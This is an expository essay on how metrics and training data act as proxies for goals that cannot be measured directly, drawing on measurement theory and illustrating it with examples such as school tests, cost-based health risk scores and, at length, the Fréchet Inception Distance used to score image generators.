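# Models as proxies: how metrics and training data stand in for goals that cannot be measured directly

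## What a proxy is and why it counts as a model

Schools exist to educate children, but nobody can measure education in full. It includes what a pupil understands, how much of it she can still use ten years later, and whether she reads when nobody makes her. School authorities measure something narrower, marks on standardised tests, and use them to compare pupils, teachers and districts. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth lists this case alongside step counts as a measure of health, gross domestic product as a measure of welfare, and citation counts as a measure of good research. Machine learning relies on the same substitution. People who build image generators want good images and people who build language models want meaningful text, but neither group can write its goal as a formula, so they compute scores and collect examples instead.

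A *target* is something people care about but cannot measure or specify in full, such as education or the quality of an image. A *proxy* is anything they can measure or collect and use in place of a target. Some proxies are datasets, such as a collection of photographs that stands in for everything a camera could see. A *metric* is a proxy that gives a number. The *misalignment* of a proxy consists of the systematic ways in which its results differ from the target. For example, if a test rewards practised exam technique, coached pupils get marks that are too high each time they take it. A low mark caused by a bad night's sleep is not misalignment, because such accidents roughly cancel out over many pupils and many mornings.

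In image generation, the target is a population of possible things. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, a doctoral dissertation on efficient neural networks, calls this population T and gives "the set of all possible human faces" as an example. Nobody has a mathematical description of T, and nobody could photograph all of it, because it includes all past and future faces. Researchers instead train a model on a sample, Ω. The faces the model generates approximate T, and Walton writes this approximation as T̃.

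Walton warns that researchers may not know how well Ω approximates T. The notation makes Ω a subset of T, which guarantees that each photograph shows a possible human face, but not that different kinds of faces appear in the right proportions. A collection of celebrity portraits, for example, lies inside T but has too many young people in good light. Researchers scoring the generator have to compare T̃ with Ω because T is not available. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the usual score for generated images, makes this comparison. Metrics, in Walton's words, are "only guides, proxying the things we wish to measure", and no existing one properly captures what makes an image good.

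### From a goal to a number

Several decisions lie between a goal and a number, and social scientists have studied them for longer than computer scientists have. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, borrow a scheme from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It starts with a background concept, meaning everything that people associate with a word. Someone narrows this to an explicit definition, builds instruments that fit the definition, and applies them to get measurements. Wallach and colleagues add that someone also has to choose a population and a way of sampling from it. For a school test the chain looks like this:

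| Link | In the school case | What people assume |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to concept | "A good education" becomes "the mathematics a pupil can do at eleven" | The definition keeps what people valued in the goal |
| Concept to data | Pupils answer forty questions on one morning | The questions cover the concept, and these pupils on this morning resemble the ones that matter |
| Data to metric | A marking scheme gives one point per correct answer and adds the points | A point stands for the same amount of mathematics on every question |
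| Metric to number | One school averages 27, another 31 | The difference comes from the pupils' mathematics and not from chance, coaching or an easier paper |

Care at one step usually cannot fix an error made at an earlier one. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. An evaluator picks some groups, then lists linguistic patterns that count as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Human annotators count the patterns in a system's output, and the evaluator adds up the counts. If the list leaves out common slurs, better annotators cannot fix the omission, because they would only count the listed patterns more accurately. By adding up the counts, the evaluator also assumes that one comparison to a disease should count as much as one comparison to an inanimate object.

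An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used as a proxy for an ability. Evaluators often don't define that ability. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), drawing on a review by Bean and colleagues, reports that more than half of the benchmarks examined rested on a contested definition or on none. This makes later disputes hard to settle. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) observes that without a precise definition, it is hard to tell a bad measurement from a disagreement about what the term means.

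At the data link the difficulty has a mathematical form, which *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) sets out. Let S be the hidden state of affairs, with distribution P_S, and let K be the measurement process, which turns each hidden state s into observed data with some probability. The observed data then follow the distribution

P_X(A) = ∫ K(A | s) P_S(ds).

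The chance of observing A is the sum, over all hidden states, of the chance that the state would produce A multiplied by how common the state is. Many different pairs of P_S and K yield the same P_X, so the data alone cannot show which pair is the real one. The paper calls this the proxy gap. A school average of 27 fits pupils who learned little and sat a fair test as well as it fits pupils who learned a lot and sat a hard one. Testing ten times as many pupils would make the average more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

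The metric link is harder to inspect when the instrument is a trained network, because nobody wrote its rules as they would for a marking scheme. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) argues that the training data, the type of model and the training procedure together determine what the network's output means. So when researchers build a measure from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts, differences in the score have to come from the intended concept and not from topic, style or length (*The Proxy Presumption*, 2026).

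A longer chain of proxies can go wrong in more places. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, in which developers turn safety into a set of scenarios, then reduce a system's behaviour in those scenarios to outputs and scores.

### The argument

A teacher who adds up marks is modelling, though it doesn't feel that way, and a very simple proxy shows why. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of a researcher who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status, meaning a person's social and economic position relative to others. If s is status, i is income, and î is the income figure in the records, then treating î as the status score means accepting two equations, s = i and î = i, which together give s = î.

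Either equation can fail. An artist with a fortune and a small salary has a higher status than her income suggests, so s = i fails for her. The other equation, î = i, failed in Britain's Universal Credit benefits system. Human Rights Watch reported that the system added up wages over a rolling month, so a claimant paid £1000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2000 a month and lose benefits. Status and income could also be related by a different equation, such as i = 4s², which Jacobs and Wallach mention. Under that equation, a person with four times the income has only twice the status. A researcher who "just uses income" has chosen one of these equations, even if she didn't notice.

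The general argument runs as follows.

1. A proxy depends on some features of the world and not on others.
2. Whoever chooses those features assumes some relation between them and the target.
3. A simplified representation that rests on assumptions, and that people use to reason about something else, is a model.
4. So a proxy in use is a model, and its verdicts can depart from the target wherever its assumptions fail.

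This conclusion depends on the definition of a model, which a critic could dispute. A 31 at the top of an exam paper represents nothing until somebody reads it as a fact about a pupil, so the conclusion applies to a proxy *in use*, meaning the number together with the assumed link that lets people reason from it. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) also treats proxies as models, calling them "a special case of measurement models", which are statistical models that connect observable properties to something nobody can observe.

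Proxies that rely on the same assumption share the errors it causes. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Other tools that rely on arrests have the same fault, so their scores would probably agree with those of COMPAS. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives a false sense of security.

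### Where the idea comes from

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations by which people measure it, a position known as operationalism. This view rules out the argument above, because if education just is the score on the test, the score cannot be wrong about education. But operationalism has serious drawbacks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. It makes length by ruler and length by timed electromagnetic pulses two different quantities, and it makes every measuring operation automatically reliable. Bridgman accepted that there were two lengths, and allowed them a common name as long as their results agreed within experimental error. Few people will accept that a parent who complains that the test leaves out essay writing has misunderstood the word "education", as operationalism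 implies.

Psychologists met this problem early because they could agree on operational definitions for so few quantities. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of hunger. An experimenter can define hunger as the time since an animal last ate, but a theorist who means the body's need for food will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. Cronbach and Meehl call a postulated attribute, such as this need, a construct. Their paper is about construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. A test gains support when the network's predictions come true and loses it when they keep failing.

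One of their examples is coaching pupils for a test. The test keeps its validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves their schoolwork as well as their scores, but has poor validity for that purpose if only the scores improve. They also show how to put rough bounds on a measure's validity. Suppose a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge, correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity, and at most 84 per cent is relevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36 per cent. The interval from 36 to 84 per cent is wide, and researchers have seldom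 computed such bounds at all. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers followed the 1955 recommendations, which leaves the validity of many popular psychological measures unknown.

Since the early 2000s, philosophers of science have extended the point from psychology to all measurement, including in physics. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) surveys this work and emphasizes the relationship between measurement and theoretical modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model-based account in which measurement has a physical level, where an instrument interacts with an object, and an abstract level, where people represent that interaction using simplifying assumptions. An *indication* is a state of the instrument, such as digits on a display or ticks on an answer sheet. An *outcome* is a claim about the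 object. Inferring an outcome from an indication requires a model, and the same indications support different outcomes under different models. Even a length reading needs a correction for the measuring rod's expansion with heat.

Exam scores fit this account closely. The Rasch model, one of the simplest that test designers use, supposes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty,

where p is the probability that a pupil answers a given question correctly. Thirty-one ticks are the indication. The ability that the model infers from them is the outcome, and it comes out higher if the questions were hard. The equation has no term for a pupil who knows the mathematics and misreads the question because she is still learning the language. Strictly, then, the model-based account makes the measuring process the thing that people model, and the mark is only an input to that model. To call the proxy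 itself a model is a convenient shorthand for the two together.

The slogan "All models are wrong but some are useful" is a section title in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979), by the statistician George Box. He illustrates it with the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which holds exactly for no real gas but is a good approximation for many. Box also makes a less famous remark that is more relevant to proxies, that "an empirical procedure implies some unstated model". His evidence comes from business forecasting. In the 1950s forecasters adopted exponential smoothing, an average of past figures in which older figures count for less, because it worked. Statisticians later realised that the method is optimal for data from one particular family of time-series models, so the forecasters had in effect assumed a model from that family without writing it down.

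### Three ways to simplify a target

Neth distinguishes three kinds of proxy by what they simplify. One kind, the *subset proxy*, depends on only some of the features that matter. Someone who cares about happiness and beauty but can measure only happiness will use a subset proxy. Test scores for software can also be subset proxies. Warden, in *All AI Benchmarks are Wrong, but some are Useful*, recalls that Google Translate's tool for translating signs and menus scored higher on test data than a rival app, Word Lens, yet users preferred Word Lens. Word Lens translated several frames a second, so people tilted the camera until a good translation appeared. The test data consisted of single still images, and the score did not measure speed.

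A *simplified formula* keeps all the features but combines them wrongly. Suppose the target is 3x + y, and someone who does not know the weights uses x + y as a proxy. An option with x = 2 and y = 6 scores 8 on the proxy, and an option with x = 4 and y = 1 scores 5. But the second option scores higher on the target, 13 to 12, because x counts three times as much as y.

A *correlated proxy* uses a feature that tends to change along with one people value, though nobody values the proxy feature for its own sake. It can work very well until the two features stop changing together.

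The same test score can be a different kind of proxy for different people. A mathematics score is a subset proxy for someone who thinks that solving equations on paper is part of being educated, but a correlated proxy for someone who thinks that exam performance merely accompanies understanding and has no value in itself. The first person will look for the score's failures among the subjects that the test leaves out, and the second will look among pupils who have learned to pass without understanding. Neth's main results concern what happens when people maximise a subset proxy. He concedes that his mathematical set-up is only a proxy for the phenomenon itself.

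### Does every measure have a gap?

Some people apply the claim to everything. On Hacker News, the commenter godelski argued that there are no objective metrics, "only proxies", since we measure even a metre with a tape measure. Physics gives this some support. Since 2019 an exact value of the Planck constant has defined the kilogram, but every instrument realises that definition only approximately. Jacobs and Wallach treat a person's height similarly. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the ruler has no bias, the average of many readings converges on the true height. Somebody still has to decide whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is the relevant quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair.

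Instrument error and an incomplete concept are different problems, though. A second commenter in the same thread gave the example of a spaceship buyer who asks only for speed. Even if the buyer can measure speed perfectly, the ship may still kill its passengers.

A chess result has no gap of either sort. The rules of chess define winning, so checkmate is itself a win rather than evidence of one. Cronbach and Meehl leave room for such cases when they allow that an operational definition can produce an "unquestionable criterion". But there is a gap when someone uses the result for another purpose, such as judging which player is stronger. One game is a weak proxy for that, and a hundred games against the same opponent are still only a proxy for strength against everybody else.

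Mathematical proof comes close to chess in how directly success can be checked. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, so a proof that passes establishes the formal statement. The only remaining gap is between goal and concept, because the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their formal definition of "prime" includes 1. Any proof that passes the checker will then be a valid proof of a different statement.

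These cases limit the claim without refuting it. A target is by definition something that nobody can measure or specify in full, so where rules specify the goal completely, there is no target in that sense and no proxy. But this makes the word "every" true partly by definition, which leaves the claim open to an objection that the statistician David Cox raised against Box's slogan in 1995. According to Wikipedia's *All models are wrong*, Cox argued that models simplify by nature, so it is unhelpful to say that all of them are wrong. If "every proxy is a model" meant only that no proxy is perfect, Cox's argument would be a decisive objection to it.

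### What the claim predicts

A proxy's assumptions fail in particular directions. Someone who knows those assumptions can often predict which cases the proxy will get wrong, and whether it will rate them too high or too low, before collecting any evidence of error.

The blog Caches to Caches gives a clear example in MonoDepth, a neural network that estimates distances from a single photograph. It is trained on paired images from a stereo camera, without measured distances, and is rewarded for distance estimates that let it reconstruct one image of a pair from the other. Good reconstruction is therefore the proxy for correct depth, on the assumption that whatever appears at a point in the image sits on the surface at that point. Glass breaks this assumption because the camera sees the scenery behind a window or a reflection in it. The network should therefore misjudge the distance to windows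 and mirrors, usually placing them too far away. Caches to Caches confirms that it misjudges them and calls this an expected consequence of the method. People who build robots that rely on the network need to know this in advance so that the robots don't drive into windows.

BLEU, the most common automatic score for machine translation, compares a system's output word by word with one or more reference translations. It is based on the assumption that good translations share words with the reference. Warden gives the example of a French sentence about a lake in autumn, for which "very beautiful in the autumn" and "very pretty in the fall" are equally good translations. If the reference contains only one of these, the other gets a low score. It follows, without any experiment, that BLEU underrates correct paraphrases and so favours systems whose vocabulary matches the reference translator's.

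The case with the most evidence comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and many used software that selected patients by predicted cost of care, as a proxy for need. Cost depends on how ill patients are, but also on how easily they can see a doctor. Among equally ill patients, those with poorer access cost less, so the software is likely to rank them too low. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* reports that unequal access leads white patients to run up higher costs than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the expected pattern in one such model. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those it selected for extra help, and *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that replacing the proxy would have raised the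 share to 46.5 per cent.

The software predicted costs well, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients, so a check on its accuracy would have found no problem. The fault was the assumption that cost equals need. Writers disagree about whether the standard tools would have caught it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* holds that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. For Jacobs and Wallach, validity checks do expose the problem, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs did not have the same health. Their view is stronger, provided that the evaluator names the concept being measured as "need" rather than "use".

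Knowing a proxy's assumption is not enough to predict its errors. To predict how "cost equals need" will fail, someone also has to know that access to doctors is unequal. Similarly, Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more, so the errors did not cancel out. Only someone who had thought about why people lie on dating websites would have foreseen that difference. Even when the direction of an error can be predicted from the assumption, its size rarely can. To measure the size, Obermeyer and colleagues needed information about patients' health that the cost model had not used.

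## How the Fréchet Inception Distance scores images

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point, and no known formula uses those numbers to separate good pictures from bad ones. Moving a portrait one pixel to the left changes almost every number without making it worse, while adding a small third eye changes very few numbers and ruins it. People can tell the difference by looking. *Rethinking FID*, by Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, calls human evaluation the gold standard, but it costs too much for developers who have to compare hundreds of versions of a model.

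One obvious way to score a generator is by likelihood, the probability it assigns to real images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected that likelihood depends heavily on assumptions about noise in the data and that a few images can dominate it. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, combined several diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The combinations generally had better likelihood than single models but did not consistently score better on measures of image quality such as FID. Since FID is also a proxy, this result shows only that the two measures do not always agree.

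Heusel and colleagues introduced FID to answer an easier question, whether a *set* of generated images resembles a set of real ones. An earlier metric, the Inception Score, ran generated images through a classifier and was high when the classifier confidently assigned each image to one category and the set as a whole covered many categories. The score involved no comparison with real images, so a generator could produce faces quite unlike those in its training data without lowering its score.

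### From images to a distance

FID requires a feature extractor, a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers for the metric to compare. The usual choice is Inception-v3, a classifier trained to sort about a million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

1. Generate about 50,000 images. Resize them and the reference images, usually the generator's training set, to 299 by 299 pixels, the size on which Inception-v3 was trained.
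2. Run every image through the network and stop just before the layer that picks a category. At that point the network has produced 2,048 grids of 8 by 8 numbers. The average of each grid is one feature, so every image gets 2,048 features.
3. For each set of images, compute the mean of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features, meaning how far the two rise and fall together. Treat the result as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 2,048 dimensions.
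4. Compute the distance between the two distributions:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the lists of feature means for the real and the generated images, and Σ_r and Σ_g are the tables of covariances, with about four million entries each. The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the two means of each feature. It is large when the generated images differ from the real ones on average, for example because they are all slightly blurred.

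The second term compares how the real and generated images vary. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. In a covariance table, those entries are the variances of the features. The power ½ is a matrix square root, the table that gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance tables are equal, the second term is 0. If a generator produces the same image every time, Σ_g is 0 and the term equals the total variance of the real images' features, however good that one image is.

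The squared Fréchet distance, also called the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average squared gap possible when pairing every point in one distribution with a point in the other. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) traces the distance to work the mathematician Maurice Fréchet published in 1957. It is hard to compute for most distributions, but the formula gives it exactly for two Gaussians.

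With a single feature the formula reduces to

FID = (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²,

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and deviation 1, and the generated images have mean 0.5 and deviation 0.8. Then FID is 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Pairing gives the same answer. The best partner for a real value x is 0.5 + 0.8x, and the average squared gap between the two is 0.29.

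Different faults can produce the same score. If the real and generated means are 0 and 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, FID is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the means are equal and the real and generated standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The first generator is consistently off and the second produces too little variety, but their scores are identical. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, criticise FID for combining resemblance and variety in this way.

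By convention, FID is the *squared* distance, so the score in the example is 0.29 rather than its square root, 0.54. Some texts print a square root, perhaps because Heusel and colleagues gave the name FID to a distance d but printed the formula for d². Generators rank in the same order either way, but halving FID reduces the square root by only 29 per cent. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) proves that the square root obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two sets is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. FID itself does not obey it, since three sets with equal spread and means of 0, 1 and 2 have an FID of 1 between neighbours but 4 between the first and the last.

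To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities in six ways, including blur, black rectangles and swirls. FID rose with each increase in damage, whereas the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved. This is good evidence that FID responds to obvious damage, but weaker evidence that it can rank two generators that both make convincing pictures. Later comparisons with human raters have given mixed results.

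### Features learned for ImageNet labels

Anyone who uses FID assumes that Inception's features capture what people notice in an image. But the network learned those features in order to label ImageNet photographs, so its features only needed to capture what helps with labelling. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, although it has categories for things people wear, such as "seat belt", "bow tie" and "mortarboard".

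Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested which parts of a generated face image influence FID the most. They computed the statistics of 49,999 faces, added one more, and measured how much each region of the added image affected the score. On average, the most influential regions lay outside the face, on objects that ImageNet has categories for. In pictures of cats, for which ImageNet has several categories, the most influential regions were much more often on the cat.

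Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then lowered FID without changing the generator. They drew 50,000 faces from 250,000 made by StyleGAN2, a widely used generator, tuning each face's odds of selection to minimise FID. The score fell by 66 per cent, from 5.30 to 1.78. For pictures of places, it fell by 72 per cent. Drops that large would normally count as a breakthrough, but the selected images were not clearly better than the rest. When they measured the same selection of faces with features from CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, the distance fell by only 4 per cent. CLIP's features also rest on assumptions, and the selected faces may have been slightly better, but most of the gain in FID was unrelated to visible quality.

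A similar distortion can happen by accident when developers use an ImageNet-trained network to help train a generator. The generator may reproduce the seat belts in the training data unusually well and get a lower FID than the quality of its faces justifies. FID is more dependable when the compared models share the same biases. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trust it to detect failed training runs and track the progress of a single run, and are most cautious about using it to compare very different architectures.

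FID also depends on the reference images. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which the same loss of quality changes FID less when the features of the reference images are spread over more dimensions. An FID of 5 on faces may therefore not indicate the same quality as an FID of 5 on landscapes.

### The Gaussian fit

FID fits a Gaussian to each set of image features, so it compares only their means and covariances and misses any other difference. Suppose one feature is +1 for every real face with glasses and −1 for every face without, and half the faces have glasses. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1. If the generator draws faint, half-formed glasses on many faces, the feature could follow a standard normal distribution, which has the same mean and variance. FID would then be 0, even though 38 per cent of the generated faces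 have a value within 0.5 of zero, where there are no real faces. The squared Fréchet distance between the actual distributions, without the Gaussian fit, is about 0.40.

Jayasumana and colleagues showed the same failure in two dimensions. They split a Gaussian into four clusters and moved them further and further apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance computed from the Gaussian formula stayed at 0.0, while an alternative distance that makes no assumption about the distribution's shape rose from 0 to 244.9.

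The features of real photographs do not follow the Gaussian distribution that FID assumes. Inception-v3 sorts images into 1,000 categories, so its features should form many clusters rather than one, and three standard statistical tests on 30,000 photographs rejected a Gaussian distribution with near certainty. With that many images, such tests detect even small departures from a Gaussian, so the result does not show how wrong FID is in practice.

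The distance between the fitted Gaussians never exceeds the distance between the original distributions, a fact that *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) uses. The fit can therefore understate the difference between real and generated features but cannot overstate it.

Researchers accept this error because FID is easier to estimate than the full Wasserstein distance. *MIND* (2026) explains that estimating the full distance from samples takes a lot of data and computation, while FID needs only means, covariances and one formula. Heusel and colleagues used only means and covariances "for practical reasons". They chose the Gaussian because it has the maximum entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond those two.

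### Too few images

A generator could produce endless images, but an evaluator scores a finite number, N, and assumes that their statistics are close enough to the generator's own. Even a perfect generator would then get an FID above 0. The mean of its sample would miss the true mean by a little, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the formula squares these misses, so they add up instead of cancelling. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that on average

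FID_N ≈ FID_∞ + K/N,

where FID_∞ is the score for an unlimited number of images and K depends on the generator.

Using the same N for every generator does not ensure a fair comparison, because K differs between generators. The part of K that comes from the means equals the total variance of the generated features, so it penalises a more varied generator more heavily. Suppose generator A has an FID_∞ of 10 and a K of 100,000, and generator B has an FID_∞ of 12 and a K of 20,000. With 10,000 images, A scores 20 and B scores 14, so B appears better. With 50,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 12.4, so A appears better. Chong and Forsyth saw such a reversal between two generators that differed only in their training run.

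One remedy for FID's sampling bias is to compute the score at 15 sample sizes, plot the results against 1/N, where N is the sample size, and extend the line to 1/N = 0. This removes most of the bias but not the other errors. In the experiment with four clusters, the corrected score was still 0.0.

FID also needs many images to give a reliable estimate. Jayasumana and colleagues needed more than 20,000 with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Developers therefore could not train generators directly on the Fréchet distance at scale until Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found a way around this requirement in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*.

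### Resizing and compression

Every image passes through ordinary software before it reaches the network, and evaluators assume that this software doesn't affect the features. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) tested this assumption in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* by comparing real photographs of faces with copies of themselves. Because the pictures were the same, FID should have been close to 0.

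| Compared with the original photographs | FID |
|---|---|
| The same photographs, shrunk with a different but properly smoothed method | 0.64 |
| The same photographs, shrunk with the resizing used in common FID software | 4.3 |
| The same photographs, shrunk by keeping some pixels and dropping the rest | 7.4 |
| The same photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, saved as JPEG files at quality 75 | about 21 |
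| Artificial faces from StyleGAN2 | about 3 |

Good resizing software blends neighbouring pixels before it discards any. The common FID programs blended too few when they resized images, which left jagged edges in hair and on the rims of glasses and changed the network's features. JPEG compression discards detail that people hardly notice, but it changes the features so much that compressed photographs of real people score seven times worse than artificial faces. According to Parmar and colleagues, recent methods typically differ by less than 1 point on the face dataset, so the choice of file format can change the score more than the differences between methods that developers are trying to measure.

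Compressing a generator's images can also improve its FID. One generator was trained on church photographs stored as JPEG files, and it reproduced the churches but not all the traces of compression. When Parmar and colleagues slightly compressed its output, FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48, although compression only removes information from a picture. They released a standard program, Clean-FID, so that different laboratories can process images in the same way. This makes their scores comparable, but the features remain just as sensitive to details that people cannot see.

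### The FID Lottery

Training an image generator involves random choices, controlled by a *seed*, the starting number for a random-number generator. Most papers report the FID of one trained model, which assumes that training it again with a different seed would give about the same score. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) tested this assumption in *The FID Lottery*, using several hundred SiT image generators trained on ImageNet.

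In the main experiment, the same model was trained 25 times with different seeds, and each trained model generated 10 separate sets of images, which gave 250 scores. The scores ranged from 33.59 (the best) to 35.69 with no change to the method. Most of the spread came from training. The average scores of the 25 models had a standard deviation of 0.44, which was 3.2 times the 0.14 for repeated sets from one model. Researchers who report error bars usually draw more images from a single model, so their error bars leave out the variation from training.

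Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time. The noise added at every training step had the largest effect, with a deviation of 0.34. The random starting weights gave 0.29, and the order of the training images gave 0.22. When they fixed all three, so that runs differed only by tiny hardware rounding errors, the deviation fell to 0.05.

Larger models and longer training did not remove the spread between seeds. Across four model sizes and up to two million training steps, the standard deviation stayed between 0.74 and 2.06 per cent of the average FID, with a median of 1.3 per cent. Dufour and colleagues also compared how quickly the best and worst of about 20 seeds reached the same score. With the largest model, the best seed needed one million steps to reach the score that the worst seed reached after two million, so it was twice as fast. With the two smallest models,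 it was 1.25 times as fast. A 30 per cent speed-up measured from a single run could therefore be due to the seed alone.

Seed variation averages out over many runs, so it is not misalignment in the strict sense. It becomes a systematic error when developers train several models and publish only the best.

Dufour and colleagues suggest several thresholds below which a difference in FID should count as inconclusive, the lowest being 1.3 per cent and the highest 3 to 4 per cent. The highest is the safest for comparing two single runs. If the FID of each run has a standard deviation of 1.3 per cent, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 per cent, and chance alone will produce a gap of more than 3.6 per cent in roughly one comparison out of twenty. Training five models of each kind and comparing their average scores would cut that margin to about 1.6 per cent. These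 figures come from one family of models on one dataset, and Dufour and colleagues warn that other generators may vary more or less.

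## Where Fréchet distances and human judgement disagree

Training the same model with several seeds shows whether a difference in FID between two models is larger than chance variation. To find out whether people can see the difference, or would rank the two models in the same order as FID does, researchers have to show people the images.

### Real or fake

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 41 generators in what was then the largest study of its kind. The generators were trained on four datasets: ImageNet, a set of bedrooms, a set of faces, and CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of animals and vehicles). More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either from a generator or from its training data, and judged whether it was real or fake. The human error rate is the share of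 wrong answers, and it is higher for generators whose images pass for photographs more often.

Stein and colleagues compared the ratings with 17 metrics, including FID, several variants of it, and others meant to isolate realism, variety or copying. Outside CIFAR10, they found no strong correlation between the human error rate and any common metric computed from Inception features. On three of the four datasets, diffusion models fooled people most often. Yet generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that learns by competing against a second network that tries to spot its fakes, often had lower FIDs, which are supposed to indicate greater realism. On the fourth dataset, which contained faces, people found the two kinds about equally convincing.

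FID also depends on variety, so a diffusion model whose realistic images all looked alike might deserve a poor score. Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet category and found that it did not explain the mismatch. GigaGAN matched the variety of the training data less closely than most diffusion models did, but still had a better FID. They also found that participants had not mistaken unusual photographs for fakes, an error that would have counted against the more varied generators. Finally, they looked for generators that reproduced their training images, and found exact copies on CIFAR10 but not on the larger datasets.

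The feature extractor mattered most. When Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, the distance agreed much better with the human ratings. Changing the formula while keeping the extractor hardly altered the ranking of the generators. However, the study ran every generator at the settings that gave its lowest FID, and other settings might have looked better to people.

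### Better images with worse scores

A similar problem appeared with text-to-image models. Podell, English and colleagues (2024) report in *FID Assessment of Generative Text-Image Foundation Models* that people praised the images from Stability AI's SDXL, although its FID was no better than that of earlier models. They conclude that text-to-image models need new metrics.

Jayasumana and colleagues deliberately created a case in which FID and human raters disagreed. They used Muse, a text-to-image model from Google that refines each image over many rounds. They ran it with all the rounds and again with some left out, using the same random seeds so that both versions drew the same content. For each of 1,633 prompts, three raters compared the two images side by side and chose the better-looking one. The full version won 92.5 per cent of the comparisons and the shortened one 6.9 per cent. But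 the full version had the worse FID, 21.40 against 18.42, and correcting for the limited number of images did not change the order.

Jayasumana and colleagues also damaged the images from the full version of Muse. These images can be stored as a grid of codes, which a decoder turns back into a picture, and the researchers replaced about one code in five with a random one. The damage is plain to see, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. In Heusel's original tests, FID had worsened with every increase in blur or noise, so its success on those kinds of damage did not extend to this one.

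Walton looked for faults that generated images can have despite a good FID. He compared high-resolution faces from three generators: StyleGAN3, with an FID of 2.79, StyleNAT, with 4.17, and StyleSwin, with 5.07. He picked the best StyleGAN3 picture he could find in a public set that was already curated, and the best of 50 for the other two. The StyleGAN3 face has strings of bead-like marks across the forehead, and its glasses have vanishing side arms and hexagonal patterns along the rims. Walton saw the beads in every StyleGAN3 image he examined. The StyleSwin face has nested rectangles on its forehead and eyes that differ in size and colour, while the StyleNAT face has blue specks around the eyes.

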